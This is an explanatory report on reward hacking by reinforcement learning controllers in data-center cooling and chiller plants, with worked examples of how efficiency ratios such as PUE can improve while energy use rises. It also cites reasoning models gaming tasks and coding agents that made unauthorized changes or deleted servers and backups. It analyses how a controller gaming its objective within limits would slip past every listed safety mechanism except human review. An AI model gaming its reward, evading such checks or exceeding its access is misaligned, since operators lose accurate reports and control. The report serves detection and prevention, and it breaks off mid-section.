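# Specification gaming by reinforcement learning systems that allocate resources in data centers, networks and power systems

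## What specification gaming means for a system that runs infrastructure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Engineers have built reinforcement learning controllers for cooling plants, computing clusters, communication networks, power equipment and roads. In all of these, the same decision recurs and meters already record the results, so a score is easy to obtain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats cooling as a natural candidate because cooling buildings takes about a tenth of the world's electricity, and a chiller plant has a clear objective (saving energy) and hard limits on comfort and safety.

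The score that a reinforcement learning system maximizes is seldom exactly what the operator wants. The owner of a data center wants cool machines and low bills for years to come, but the meter measures kilowatt-hours over the past five minutes. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red brick upside down.

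Most current research on specification gaming concerns language models rather than controllers. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found gaming in every model they tested. They also found that, in four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. *RH-Detect* (2026) pools eleven public datasets to measure how well language models can detect specification gaming.

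### One small controller

In this invented example, a single chiller supplies cold water to a server hall. Every five minutes, the controller reads an observation, which consists of the outdoor temperature, the temperature of the water returning from the hall, and the servers' electrical load. It then takes an action by choosing a setpoint from 7°C to 14°C, the target temperature that the chiller's low-level controls will hold for the next five minutes. The reward at the end of the interval is the negative of the electricity the chiller used, so using less gives a higher reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distinguishes the policy from the learning algorithm, which keeps revising the policy based on past actions and the rewards that followed.

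The learner tries to raise the long-run total, and not just the next reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The long view matters in a cooling plant. Cooling the water before a hot afternoon costs electricity now and saves it later, and a policy that looked only five minutes ahead would never do it.

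A learner can train in a simulator, on logs from the existing plant, or on the live system. In a simulator it can try millions of setpoints at no risk, but it also learns the simulator's errors. Logs come from real equipment but contain only the actions that the old controller took, so the learner has to estimate what untried setpoints would have done. Training on the live system shows those effects directly, but every bad experiment costs money or wears out a machine.

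### When raising a proxy can hurt

The chiller's electricity is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the operator cares about. Suppose the operator actually cares about all the electricity that cooling takes, including the fans that blow air across the cold-water coils. Warmer water makes the chiller's job easier and the fans' job harder. Two policies might then compare like this over an hour:

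| Policy | Chiller (kWh) | Fans (kWh) | Total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water, 7°C | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Warm water, 14°C | 80 | 50 | 130 |

The reward counts only the first column, so training pushes toward warm water, and the bill goes up.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into a definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's value under the true reward and $J_2$ its value under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

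$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

With $\pi$ as the warm-water policy and $\pi'$ as the cold-water one, the chiller meets the definition because −130 is less than −120 and −80 is greater than −100. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy change that raises it can never lower the true value.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it can never score higher by doing something the owner values less. Roughly, an omission is harmless when everything omitted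 matters less, combined, than any one thing that remains, and the fans in the example don't meet that condition.

The main theorem is discouraging. Over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that may choose at random between two plans at the start and then keep to the chosen plan. If two non-constant rewards never produce a reversal, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture of the two follows the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises continuously from the lowest to the highest under both rewards. Any other policy therefore ties with one mixture on the true reward, at $\lambda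 = \alpha$, and with one on the proxy, at $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat that policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is a reversal. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered, but it does not hold when the operator chooses from a finite set of policies. With six fixed schedules, for example, there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward and still cannot mislead the operator. However, nothing guarantees that the metric the operator uses is such a proxy.

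Operators have less reason to worry than the theorem alone suggests. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even where no learner would ever come across it, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a learner finds the reversal depends on, among other things, how capable it is. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that tracks the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This version suits infrastructure well because operators already have a reference policy in the rule-based controller that ran the plant before and usually stays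 on as the fallback. The practical question is then whether the learned policy leaves the operator worse off than going back to that controller would.

### Four behaviors that look alike

When a learned controller behaves oddly, engineers have to decide whether the behavior is specification gaming. The warm-water policy is gaming because it actually lowers the chiller's meter reading but leaves the operator worse off.

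Now suppose the simulator omits the power surge when the chiller starts. The policy learns to switch the chiller off and on every five minutes and collects a large saving in simulation, but on the real machine the surge cancels the saving. This is model exploitation, the choice of actions that look good only because a simulator or a learned predictor is wrong about them. Krakovna and colleagues classify such cases as specification gaming because they count the training environment as part of the specification. A plant operator has good reason to distinguish model exploitation from the gaming of a flawed reward, because the two need different fixes. The chiller problem requires a more accurate simulator, since a better reward would leave the simulator's error in place. The warm water would have scored well even in a perfect simulator, so preventing it requires a better reward.

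During a heat wave beyond anything in the training data, the policy might pick poor setpoints, raising electricity use and letting the hall warm up. No measure improves, so this is ordinary failure on unfamiliar data. The controller might also start chilling water at three in the morning because the outdoor air is cool and the stored cold will cover the afternoon. The chiller, fans and servers all perform better, and the controller has found a good idea that no human had thought of. Krakovna and colleagues' example of such an idea is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move startled expert players and proved pivotal in the game.

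Three measurements are enough to tell most cases apart: the reward the simulator or predictor forecast, the reward the real meters recorded, and a separate measure of what the operator wanted. The comparison is always with the fallback controller under similar conditions.

| Behavior | Forecast reward | Reward on the real system | Separate measure of the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Better | Better | Worse |
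| Model exploitation | Better | No better, or worse | No better, or worse |
| Failure on unfamiliar data | Unreliable | Worse | Worse |
| Legitimate surprise | Better | Better | As good or better |

The second and third rows can be hard to tell apart because the forecast is wrong in both, but the errors occur in different places. In model exploitation, the errors are optimistic and cluster on the actions the policy chooses most often, even on ordinary days. When the cause is unfamiliar data, the errors vary with the weather, regardless of what the controller does.

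The last column is the difficult one because it requires measuring something the reward leaves out and deciding what the operator meant. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, the design specification, which is the objective the designer wrote down, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. In specification gaming, the system's behavior satisfies the design specification but departs from the ideal one. But the ideal specification is mostly unwritten, so if the three-in-the-morning chilling wears out a pump in four years instead of ten, reasonable engineers could disagree about which row it belongs in. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. A faulty sensor also makes the rows harder to tell apart,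 since its reading can be both an input to the policy and part of the score.

### Limits and penalties

Much of what an operator wants takes the form of a limit. The air entering the servers must stay below 27°C, say. A designer can express this as a penalty, subtracting something from the reward whenever the hall gets too warm, or can keep it out of the reward altogether and pose a constrained problem:

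$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_{C_i}$ is its expected total of some unwanted quantity, such as minutes above 27°C, and $d_i$ is the largest total the operator will accept.

A policy that maximizes reward will violate a penalized limit whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the reward penalizes each five-minute interval above 27°C as much as using 5 kWh, and letting the hall run that warm on a hot afternoon saves 8 kWh per interval. The best policy under that reward overheats the hall all afternoon. Operators generally know what temperature their equipment tolerates, but hardly anyone knows how many kilowatt-hours a minute of overheating is worth. An enormous penalty avoids the need for that figure, but the energy term may then have so little effect on training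 that the policy learns to run the plant needlessly cold. The same choice arises for a service-level objective, a promise such as a maximum response time for most requests, which can be placed inside the reward or outside it.

Designers have tried several ways of handling hard limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, ranks the penalties in its reward by priority. The learner receives a large negative reward until its action satisfies every hard limit, and can earn a positive reward only after that. Softer concerns, such as switching chillers too often, are handled with weights. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes a data center with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. When a simulated outage cuts the site off from the grid, any unmet demand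 counts as a hard violation. The controller that Google and DeepMind tried at two sites run with the building-management company Trane discards unsafe actions before it compares the rest on energy use, and returns control to the existing rules if no safe action remains.

Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to simply maximizing a reward, but a limit is still a specification and can still be wrong. The formula above bounds an expected total, so a policy could satisfy it with a long breach once a year. Cheap operation often lies at the edge of what a limit permits, and a good optimizer will settle there, so the safety margin has to be built into $d_i$. A limit also doesn't protect anything that nobody thought to list, so a cap on air temperature would have done nothing about the fans.

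### Four grades of evidence

A claim about a learned controller can rest on very different kinds of evidence. In a live deployment, the controller routinely runs real equipment or serves real users. A live trial also involves real equipment or users, but for a limited time and usually under close supervision. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes the work with Trane, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at its two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the work at both sites as live field experiments, not as a lasting rollout.

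In a replay, researchers feed recorded data to the controller and calculate how its choices would have turned out. In a simulation, a model also supplies the equipment's responses. The two are easy to confuse. *PowerZooJax* uses real records of Google's computing workloads and real British electricity prices, but it is a simulation because software calculates how the data center's battery drains and how its rooms warm up.

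The grades of evidence also support different conclusions about gaming. A simulation can show that a reward, as written, favors unwanted behavior, but not how often that behavior would occur in a plant with alarms and operators. Live evidence is a better guide to that frequency, but only for the quantities somebody measured. A fault did no harm if an engineer caught it before launch or a safeguard stopped it.

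### The public record of harm

A brief search of incident databases and of news from 2025 and 2026 found no documented case of live harm from an infrastructure controller that gamed its reward, though it could easily have missed one. Among the closest entries, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, one lasting 13 hours, after the coding tool Kiro made unauthorized changes to live systems. Amazon blamed user error. AI Incident Database's *AWS RDS* page lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted the servers, database and backups of an online course platform in February 2026. Both cases involve coding tools with too much access, and neither account describes a system raising a score. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes wear on batteries, generators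 and cooling units caused by swings in AI's demand for electricity, not by an AI controller's decisions.

The databases are large enough to make the gap notable. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, between February and April 2026, which brought the numbering to 1470. One of the archive's labeling schemes names reward hacking within a category for systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of people. According to AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 261 incidents fall under the broader heading of system safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those are labeled "lack of capability or robustness". If each incident carries one label, that leaves eight for the other four categories combined, including the one that covers reward hacking. MIT cautions, however, that a language model assigns the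 labels and that voluntary reporting skews the sample. A separate scheme records technical causes, the most common of which is generalization failure, with 68 incidents. AI Incident Database's *GMF* page displays only the five most common causes, so a rare one would not appear there.

A real case might also never reach these archives. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that network operators are reluctant to disclose failures, that the main databases lean toward harms visible to consumers, and that the OECD's monitor draws on published news, which seldom covers a company's internal faults. The European Union's AI Act requires a report on infrastructure only after "serious and irreversible disruption", and India's telecom rules require one within six hours but only for security incidents, so a routing system that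 quietly gave some districts worse service would trigger neither. Even a reported case might not be recognizable as specification gaming. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that the two leading databases had no field for an incident's cause, and *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) notes that outsiders seldom know the exact cause.

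Gaming is especially hard to discover because it often improves the same number that operators watch on their dashboards. But the harm may really be rare. Rudner and Toner argued in 2021 that specification problems were unlikely to do major damage while machine learning stayed in narrow uses, often with explicit rules around it, and many infrastructure controllers fit that description. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the harm is rare or just goes undetected. The cases available to examine are those that engineers and researchers have written up themselves, with descriptions of their rewards, monitors and fallback controllers.

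## Data center cooling and the efficiency ratios it is scored on

In 2016 Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy for cooling at one of its data centers by 40%. Its engineers had trained the system on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's usual efficiency ratio. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility energy}}{\text{energy used by computing equipment}}.$$

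A site with no cooling and no electrical losses would have a PUE of 1. Anything above 1 is overhead, so lower is better. Le, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, give 1.7 as a typical average and 1.07 for a Facebook site in Oregon that cools its servers with outside air. Dividing by computing energy makes sense because a busy site needs more cooling than an idle one, and its operator shouldn't be scored worse for that. But PUE can also fall because computing energy has risen, and some of the energy counted as computing is used for cooling.

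### How PUE can improve while energy use rises

Most servers contain small fans that blow air over the chips. PUE counts the fans' electricity as computing, as Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* explains. When the air in the hall gets warmer, the chillers have less to do, but the server fans speed up. In this invented example, the servers do the same work in both columns:

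| | Cooler air | Warmer air |
|---|---|---|
| Computing without fans (MW) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Server fans (MW) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cooling (MW) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Total (MW) | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| PUE | 11.5 / 10.0 = 1.15 | 11.6 / 10.4 ≈ 1.115 |

PUE improves even though the site uses 0.1 MW more. If the operator wants to use less energy for the same computing, this mismatch makes PUE a proxy that a system can game.

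The loophole is wider than the example suggests. Let $C$ be the cooling power and $I$ the computing power including fans, and ignore other overhead, so that PUE is $1 + C/I$. Suppose a change cuts cooling by $a$ and raises fan power by $b$. Total power falls only if $a > b$. PUE falls whenever

$$\frac{C-a}{I+b} < \frac{C}{I}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad a > -\frac{C}{I}\,b.$$

The minus sign means that $a$ can be negative. At a PUE of 1.15, a controller could add 1 kW of fan power and 0.1 kW of cooling power and still improve its score. Excluding fan power from the denominator corrects the ranking in the example (about 1.21 for cooler air and 1.22 for warmer), but the operator then has to know how much power the fans use.

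*How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, from the US government's Energy Star efficiency program, describes the same effect. In its example, an operator raises the temperature of the air entering the servers from 79°F to 84°F (26°C to 29°C). Cooling energy falls by 10%, but the computing equipment uses 20% more energy, so the site's total rises by 8% even though PUE improves. If cooling is the only overhead, those percentages correspond to a PUE falling from about 1.67 to 1.5. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the 20% looks high, since fans usually make up about a tenth of a server's load.

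Hewlett-Packard did measure the effect. It ran the same task at four temperatures and added up the energy costs of servers, cooling, power conversion and lighting. Upsite's *Airflow Management Considerations for a New Data Center* reproduces the results, which date from 2011:

| Air entering the servers | PUE | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 1.27 | $510 |
| 25°C | 1.20 | $501 |
| 30°C | 1.19 | $565 |
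| 35°C | 1.18 | $601 |

Up to 25°C the ratio and the bill improved together. Beyond that, PUE went on improving slightly while the cost rose by a fifth.

The temperature above which total power rises depends on the equipment. Upsite's article also models an 800 kW hall with newer servers. Total power there is lowest at 25°C and doesn't exceed its 20°C level until the air is warmer than 30°C. By 40°C it is 8% higher, although the cooling part of PUE has dropped from 1.24 to 1.19. In a second calculation, for a site in Albuquerque that can cool with outside air, costs keep falling up to 40°C. At such a site, the warm setting that gives the best PUE may be the right one.

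The problem persists with liquid cooling. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* draws on measurements of a liquid-cooled server that, while training a machine learning model, used about 0.28% more power for each extra degree Celsius of coolant temperature. In a 10 MW hall, raising the coolant temperature by 10°C would add roughly 280 kW, and PUE would count all of it as computing power.

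PUE can also get worse when a data center becomes more efficient. When Microsoft removed the fans from its servers, its PUE got worse, but it did more work for each unit of power, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Eliminates Server Fans, Despite PUE Hit*. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that PUE gets worse whenever a site saves computing energy and its cooling energy stays the same. If a controller places computing jobs as well as running the cooling, a reward based on PUE would therefore discourage it from saving power on the servers.

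A firm limit on air temperature closes much of the loophole. Energy Star advises against running above 27°C for long, and in Hewlett-Packard's test the energy bill had barely started to diverge from PUE at that temperature, if at all. But the right limit depends on the servers and the cooling plant.

### What energy per ton of cooling leaves out

Google later reported its results in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power a cooling plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat removal, originally defined as the cooling from a ton of ice melting over a day.

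This ratio also leaves out the server fans, and it fails in the same example. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. With cooler air, the plant uses 1,500 kW to remove 10 MW of heat (about 2,840 tons), or 0.53 kW per ton. With warmer air, it uses 1,200 kW to remove 10.4 MW (about 2,960 tons), or 0.41 kW per ton. The ratio improves by 23%, even though the site as a whole uses more electricity. The improvement is larger than the 20% drop in cooling power because the extra heat from the fans counts as extra cooling delivered.

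Kilowatts per ton does not account for whether the building needs the cooling. Suppose a plant uses 600 kW to deliver 1,000 tons, and a controller then overcools the building, raising the output to 1,100 tons and the power to 640 kW. The ratio improves from 0.60 to 0.58, but the electricity bill rises. The ratio also omits the water that cooling towers evaporate and the wear from starting and stopping machines. Weather affects it too, since a plant rejects heat more easily on a cold day.

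### Google's move from advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system, which made recommendations. The engineers trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict the site's average future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the engineers could rule out recommendations that would break an operating limit. In a live trial, PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off.

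The 40% saving applies to cooling energy. It cut PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by only 15%, because electrical losses and other inefficiencies also contribute to the overhead. The same cut in overhead would lower a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10.

The operators initially suspected something close to specification gaming. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who led the work, recalls that he and the plant operators looked at the first recommendations and thought the system had "learned the wrong thing". They tried them anyway, and energy use fell sharply. According to Gao, the system kept to the same temperatures, minimum pump speeds and limits on switching chillers as the operators had. This is good evidence that the savings were legitimate, though unexpected, since server fans have little reason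 to speed up if the air is no warmer. But Google didn't publish the servers' own power use, which would have settled the question.

Carrying out the recommendations by hand took a lot of effort, so the operators asked for automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which was deployed live at several Google data centers. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy consumption. The system chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints, and the site's local controls checked the choice before acting on it.

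Performance, in kilowatts per ton, was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Over that period the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%, because the measure was different and Google had deliberately restricted the new system to a narrower operating range. Gamble and Gao don't explain how they adjusted the comparison for weather or load.

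The system discovered that it could use winter weather to make colder water than usual. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said this reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data center. This is plausibly another unexpected but legitimate strategy, though kilowatts per ton alone couldn't prove it. A better test would compare the whole site's electricity and water use on similar winter days with and without the colder water.

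### Eight safety mechanisms, and what each could catch

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for keeping the 2018 system safe. Most deal with known limits or the handover to other controls.

| Mechanism | What it does | Could it catch specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the system has low confidence | It could stop some model exploitation, but not the gaming of a flawed objective |
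| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against one list of limits in the cloud and another at the site | No, it catches only an action that would breach a limit |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches while the AI is in control | No, it catches only a breached limit |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state after a breach | No, it responds only to a breached limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | No, it makes the handover gentler |
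| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the plant in contact | No, it helps with lost connections |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends | Not by themselves, but they give operators a baseline for comparison |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI or switch it off at any time | Yes, if the operators notice the problem |

If a controller learned the warm-air trick described in the worked example but kept the air just inside its temperature limit, both layers of verification would approve the action, and monitoring would find no breach to trigger a failover. The action would also pass the uncertainty check if the plant had often run that warm before, because the networks could then predict the result accurately. In that case, all of these safeguards would miss the fault, which would be in the objective rather than the predictions.

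The operators are the remaining check, but they would see the efficiency ratio improving. To notice the problem, they would need to look at the site's total power, or switch back to the old rules for a while and compare the two bills. Google already had the controls to make that comparison. The narrower operating range was a ninth precaution, not included in the list, and it leaves an optimizer fewer ways to exploit a bad measure.

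### Reinforcement learning or model-predictive control?

Neither of Google's two posts uses the term "reinforcement learning", but Gao uses it in the Sequoia interview and describes improving PUE as another game for the kind of system that had mastered Go. Le and colleagues also describe Google's controller as deep reinforcement learning, but add that Google released no technical details.

The main alternative label is model-predictive control, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as a method that "repeatedly solves a finite-horizon control problem using an explicit model". The 2018 system looks similar, since it predicted the effects of many possible actions, chose the best, and repeated this every five minutes. It also improved as it gathered more data from the plants it ran, which fits the broad definition of reinforcement learning. The 2016 system fits that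 definition less well because people decided whether to act on its recommendations.

The labels are no clearer for a system whose details are public. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a live trial on a Google server floor and calls it an application of reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title. Two of the three reviewers on the paper's NIPS page also used that term, while the third called the method model-predictive control. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) covers it as reinforcement learning, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts it in a family separate from reinforcement learning. The label matters little for specification gaming, because either kind of controller can exploit a poor objective, as well as errors in a model if it plans with one.

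Lazic and colleagues' controller set the fan speeds and water valves of dozens of air handlers, the units that blow cold air onto the server floor. It first spent about three hours making small random changes, within safe ranges, to learn how the room responded. Every 30 seconds after that, it chose the settings that minimized

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{i}\left[\sum_{s} q_s\left(x_i^s[\tau]-x_{\text{target}}^s\right)^2+\sum_{c} r_c\left(u_i^c[\tau]-u_{\min}^c\right)^2\right].$$

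The first part penalizes temperatures and pressures $x$ that stray from their targets, and the second penalizes fan speeds and valve openings $u$ above their minimums. Both parts are summed over every air handler $i$ and every step $\tau$ of the planning period, and the weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ set their relative importance. Fan speeds and valve openings had hard limits on their range and rate of change, but temperatures and pressures had only targets. The pressure target also helped with the server-fan problem, because the right pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles pushes air through the servers and reduces the work their own fans must do.

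The trial measured both the objective and the dollar cost, which is rare. The control cost, in the objective's units, was 116.7 over a day of operation, against 142.2 for the existing controllers over a week, a reduction of 18%. The dollar cost fell by 6%. A second version, which controlled the cold aisle temperature directly, cut the dollar cost by 9.3%. This isn't gaming, since the outcome did improve, but the first version's improvement was three times as large in the objective as in dollars. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports a "17.9% cost reduction", which matches the fall in the objective, not the fall in dollars.

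Lazic and colleagues don't describe an automatic fallback. In their comparison, the old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, so switching back may be better in some conditions even when the new controller saves money on average.

### Learning from a simulator and learning from logs

Meta trained its controller in a simulator, having warned that experimenting on a live data center could cause power losses (Meta, 2022). Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a live trial that began in one of its regions in 2021 and which the company was extending to other existing data centers. The policy sets how much air the supply fans deliver, and the reward reflects energy or water use, though Meta hasn't published the formula. Limits apply to the rise in cold-aisle temperature and the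 air pressure between the aisles. On average, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their permitted range.

The training method could allow model exploitation. The learner starts from real past conditions, tries many airflow settings in the simulator, and keeps the ones with the best rewards as examples for the policy to copy. If the simulator overestimates the reward for some settings, those are the most likely to be kept. The live results make a large error unlikely, because the supply fans did use less energy. But that figure excludes the servers' own fans, which might have to work harder when the supply fans deliver less air. The pressure limit should help prevent this, and publishing the servers' power use would show whether it did. Meta doesn't describe a fallback controller.

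Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without a simulator. They trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China, then tested it on the real equipment for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The reward at each step was

$$r = r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right).$$

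Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of cooling unit $m$, cubed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, and $o_m$ is the opening of the unit's water valve. $T_n$ is a cold-aisle temperature reading and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, each with its own threshold $\rho$. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive, and the $\beta$ weights bring the terms to a similar scale. The cold-aisle threshold was 25°C. Before weighting, the penalty for a reading is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.7 at the threshold and 3 at three degrees above it.

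The 25°C limit is therefore a penalty inside the reward. Such a penalty encourages safe behavior but doesn't guarantee it, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. Le and colleagues, who tested controllers on recorded data from a tropical data center, warn that with fixed penalty weights a learner may optimize only for energy or only for the limits. Zhan and colleagues checked for this on a test rig with 22 servers by multiplying the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10. The policy stayed within the limit every time, and its energy use changed little. Two competing learning methods on the same rig did save energy by exceeding the temperature limit, which is the closest these cooling studies come to gaming. This happened in a laboratory, and a temperature sensor was enough to reveal it.

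In the production rooms, cooling efficiency improved by 14% to 21%, with no temperature violations. The measure was the energy of the cooling units divided by the energy of the servers, so, like PUE, it can also improve when the servers use more energy. Zhan and colleagues published both parts of the ratio, so readers can check for this. In one room in May, the servers drew 552 to 555 kW under the old controllers and 549 to 550 kW under the learned policy, while the cooling units went from about 24 kW to 20 kW. The ratio improved because cooling power fell, not because server power rose. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisle was also slightly cooler under the learned policy, so there was no obvious reason for the server fans to speed up.

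The learned policy may also have increased the chillers' electricity use, which isn't part of the score, by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves a little wider. Zhan and colleagues compared the chilled-water pumps and the water temperature before and after the policy took over and found no noticeable change. This is a suitable check, but measuring the chillers' power would have been more direct, and two rooms may be too small a part of a large site for the effect to show.

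As the main safeguard, the data center's operator handed over control in stages, first 4 cooling units, then 6, then all 10 or 11 in a room. At each stage, the remaining units stayed on their old controllers. Zhan and colleagues also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes, but they don't describe an automatic fallback.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) points out that logs from rule-based controllers cover only a narrow range of settings. Lazic and colleagues had already seen the effect in practice, when a controller based on a week of old logs cost more to run than one based on three hours of deliberate experiments. A learner that strays far from its logs can badly overestimate the value of untried settings, so Zhan and colleagues penalized actions that differed too much from the recorded ones. They also built a basic symmetry of physics into the model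 to make its predictions more reliable where data were sparse.

No source shows a deployed cooling system gaming PUE. Hewlett-Packard's measurements confirm the effect that would make such gaming possible, but temperature limits in the deployed systems left less room to exploit it. The public evidence can't rule it out at Google or Meta, because neither company has published server power alongside its savings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy a site actually saves. An operator can measure the actual savings with little effort by recording the site's total power, and the computing work done, with the learned controller on and off.

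## Chiller plants at two Trane sites

Google and DeepMind also adapted the data-center controller to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The building-management company Trane supplied the existing controls at both sites. The team called the new controller BCOOLER and tested it live for about three months at each site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the algorithm, the limits and the faults that the team found, in far more detail than Google published for its data centers. It reports no specification gaming, but one behavior that the team counts as an improvement would have defeated the purpose of a limit if a different sensor had been faulty.

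A chiller plant supplies cold water to buildings, where fans blow air across the pipes that carry it. The water comes back warmer, and a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves its heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs through cooling towers outdoors, where evaporation carries the heat away. Running the towers harder takes more power but makes the water in the second loop colder, so the chillers use less power. A large plant has several chillers, towers and pumps, and its controller sets how many of each to run and the target temperatures and flows. Both sites normally used a controller with hand-written rules, which served as the fallback during the trials.

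### How BCOOLER chose its settings

BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in a five-minute interval. For each interval, the controller read 50 measurements and had about a minute to choose up to 12 settings. At one site, the settings included a water temperature between 40°F and 52°F (4°C and 11°C) for each of three chillers, and the number of pumps and towers to run.

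Even four values for each adjustable temperature or flow would have given about 10 million combinations. The program dropped those that broke a limit on the settings themselves and kept at most about 100,000 of the rest as candidates. Most candidates were close to the current settings, but a few were farther away to allow larger changes. Ten neural networks then predicted 25 quantities for each candidate: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and 24 sensor readings that had limits, such as the highest temperature of the supply water.

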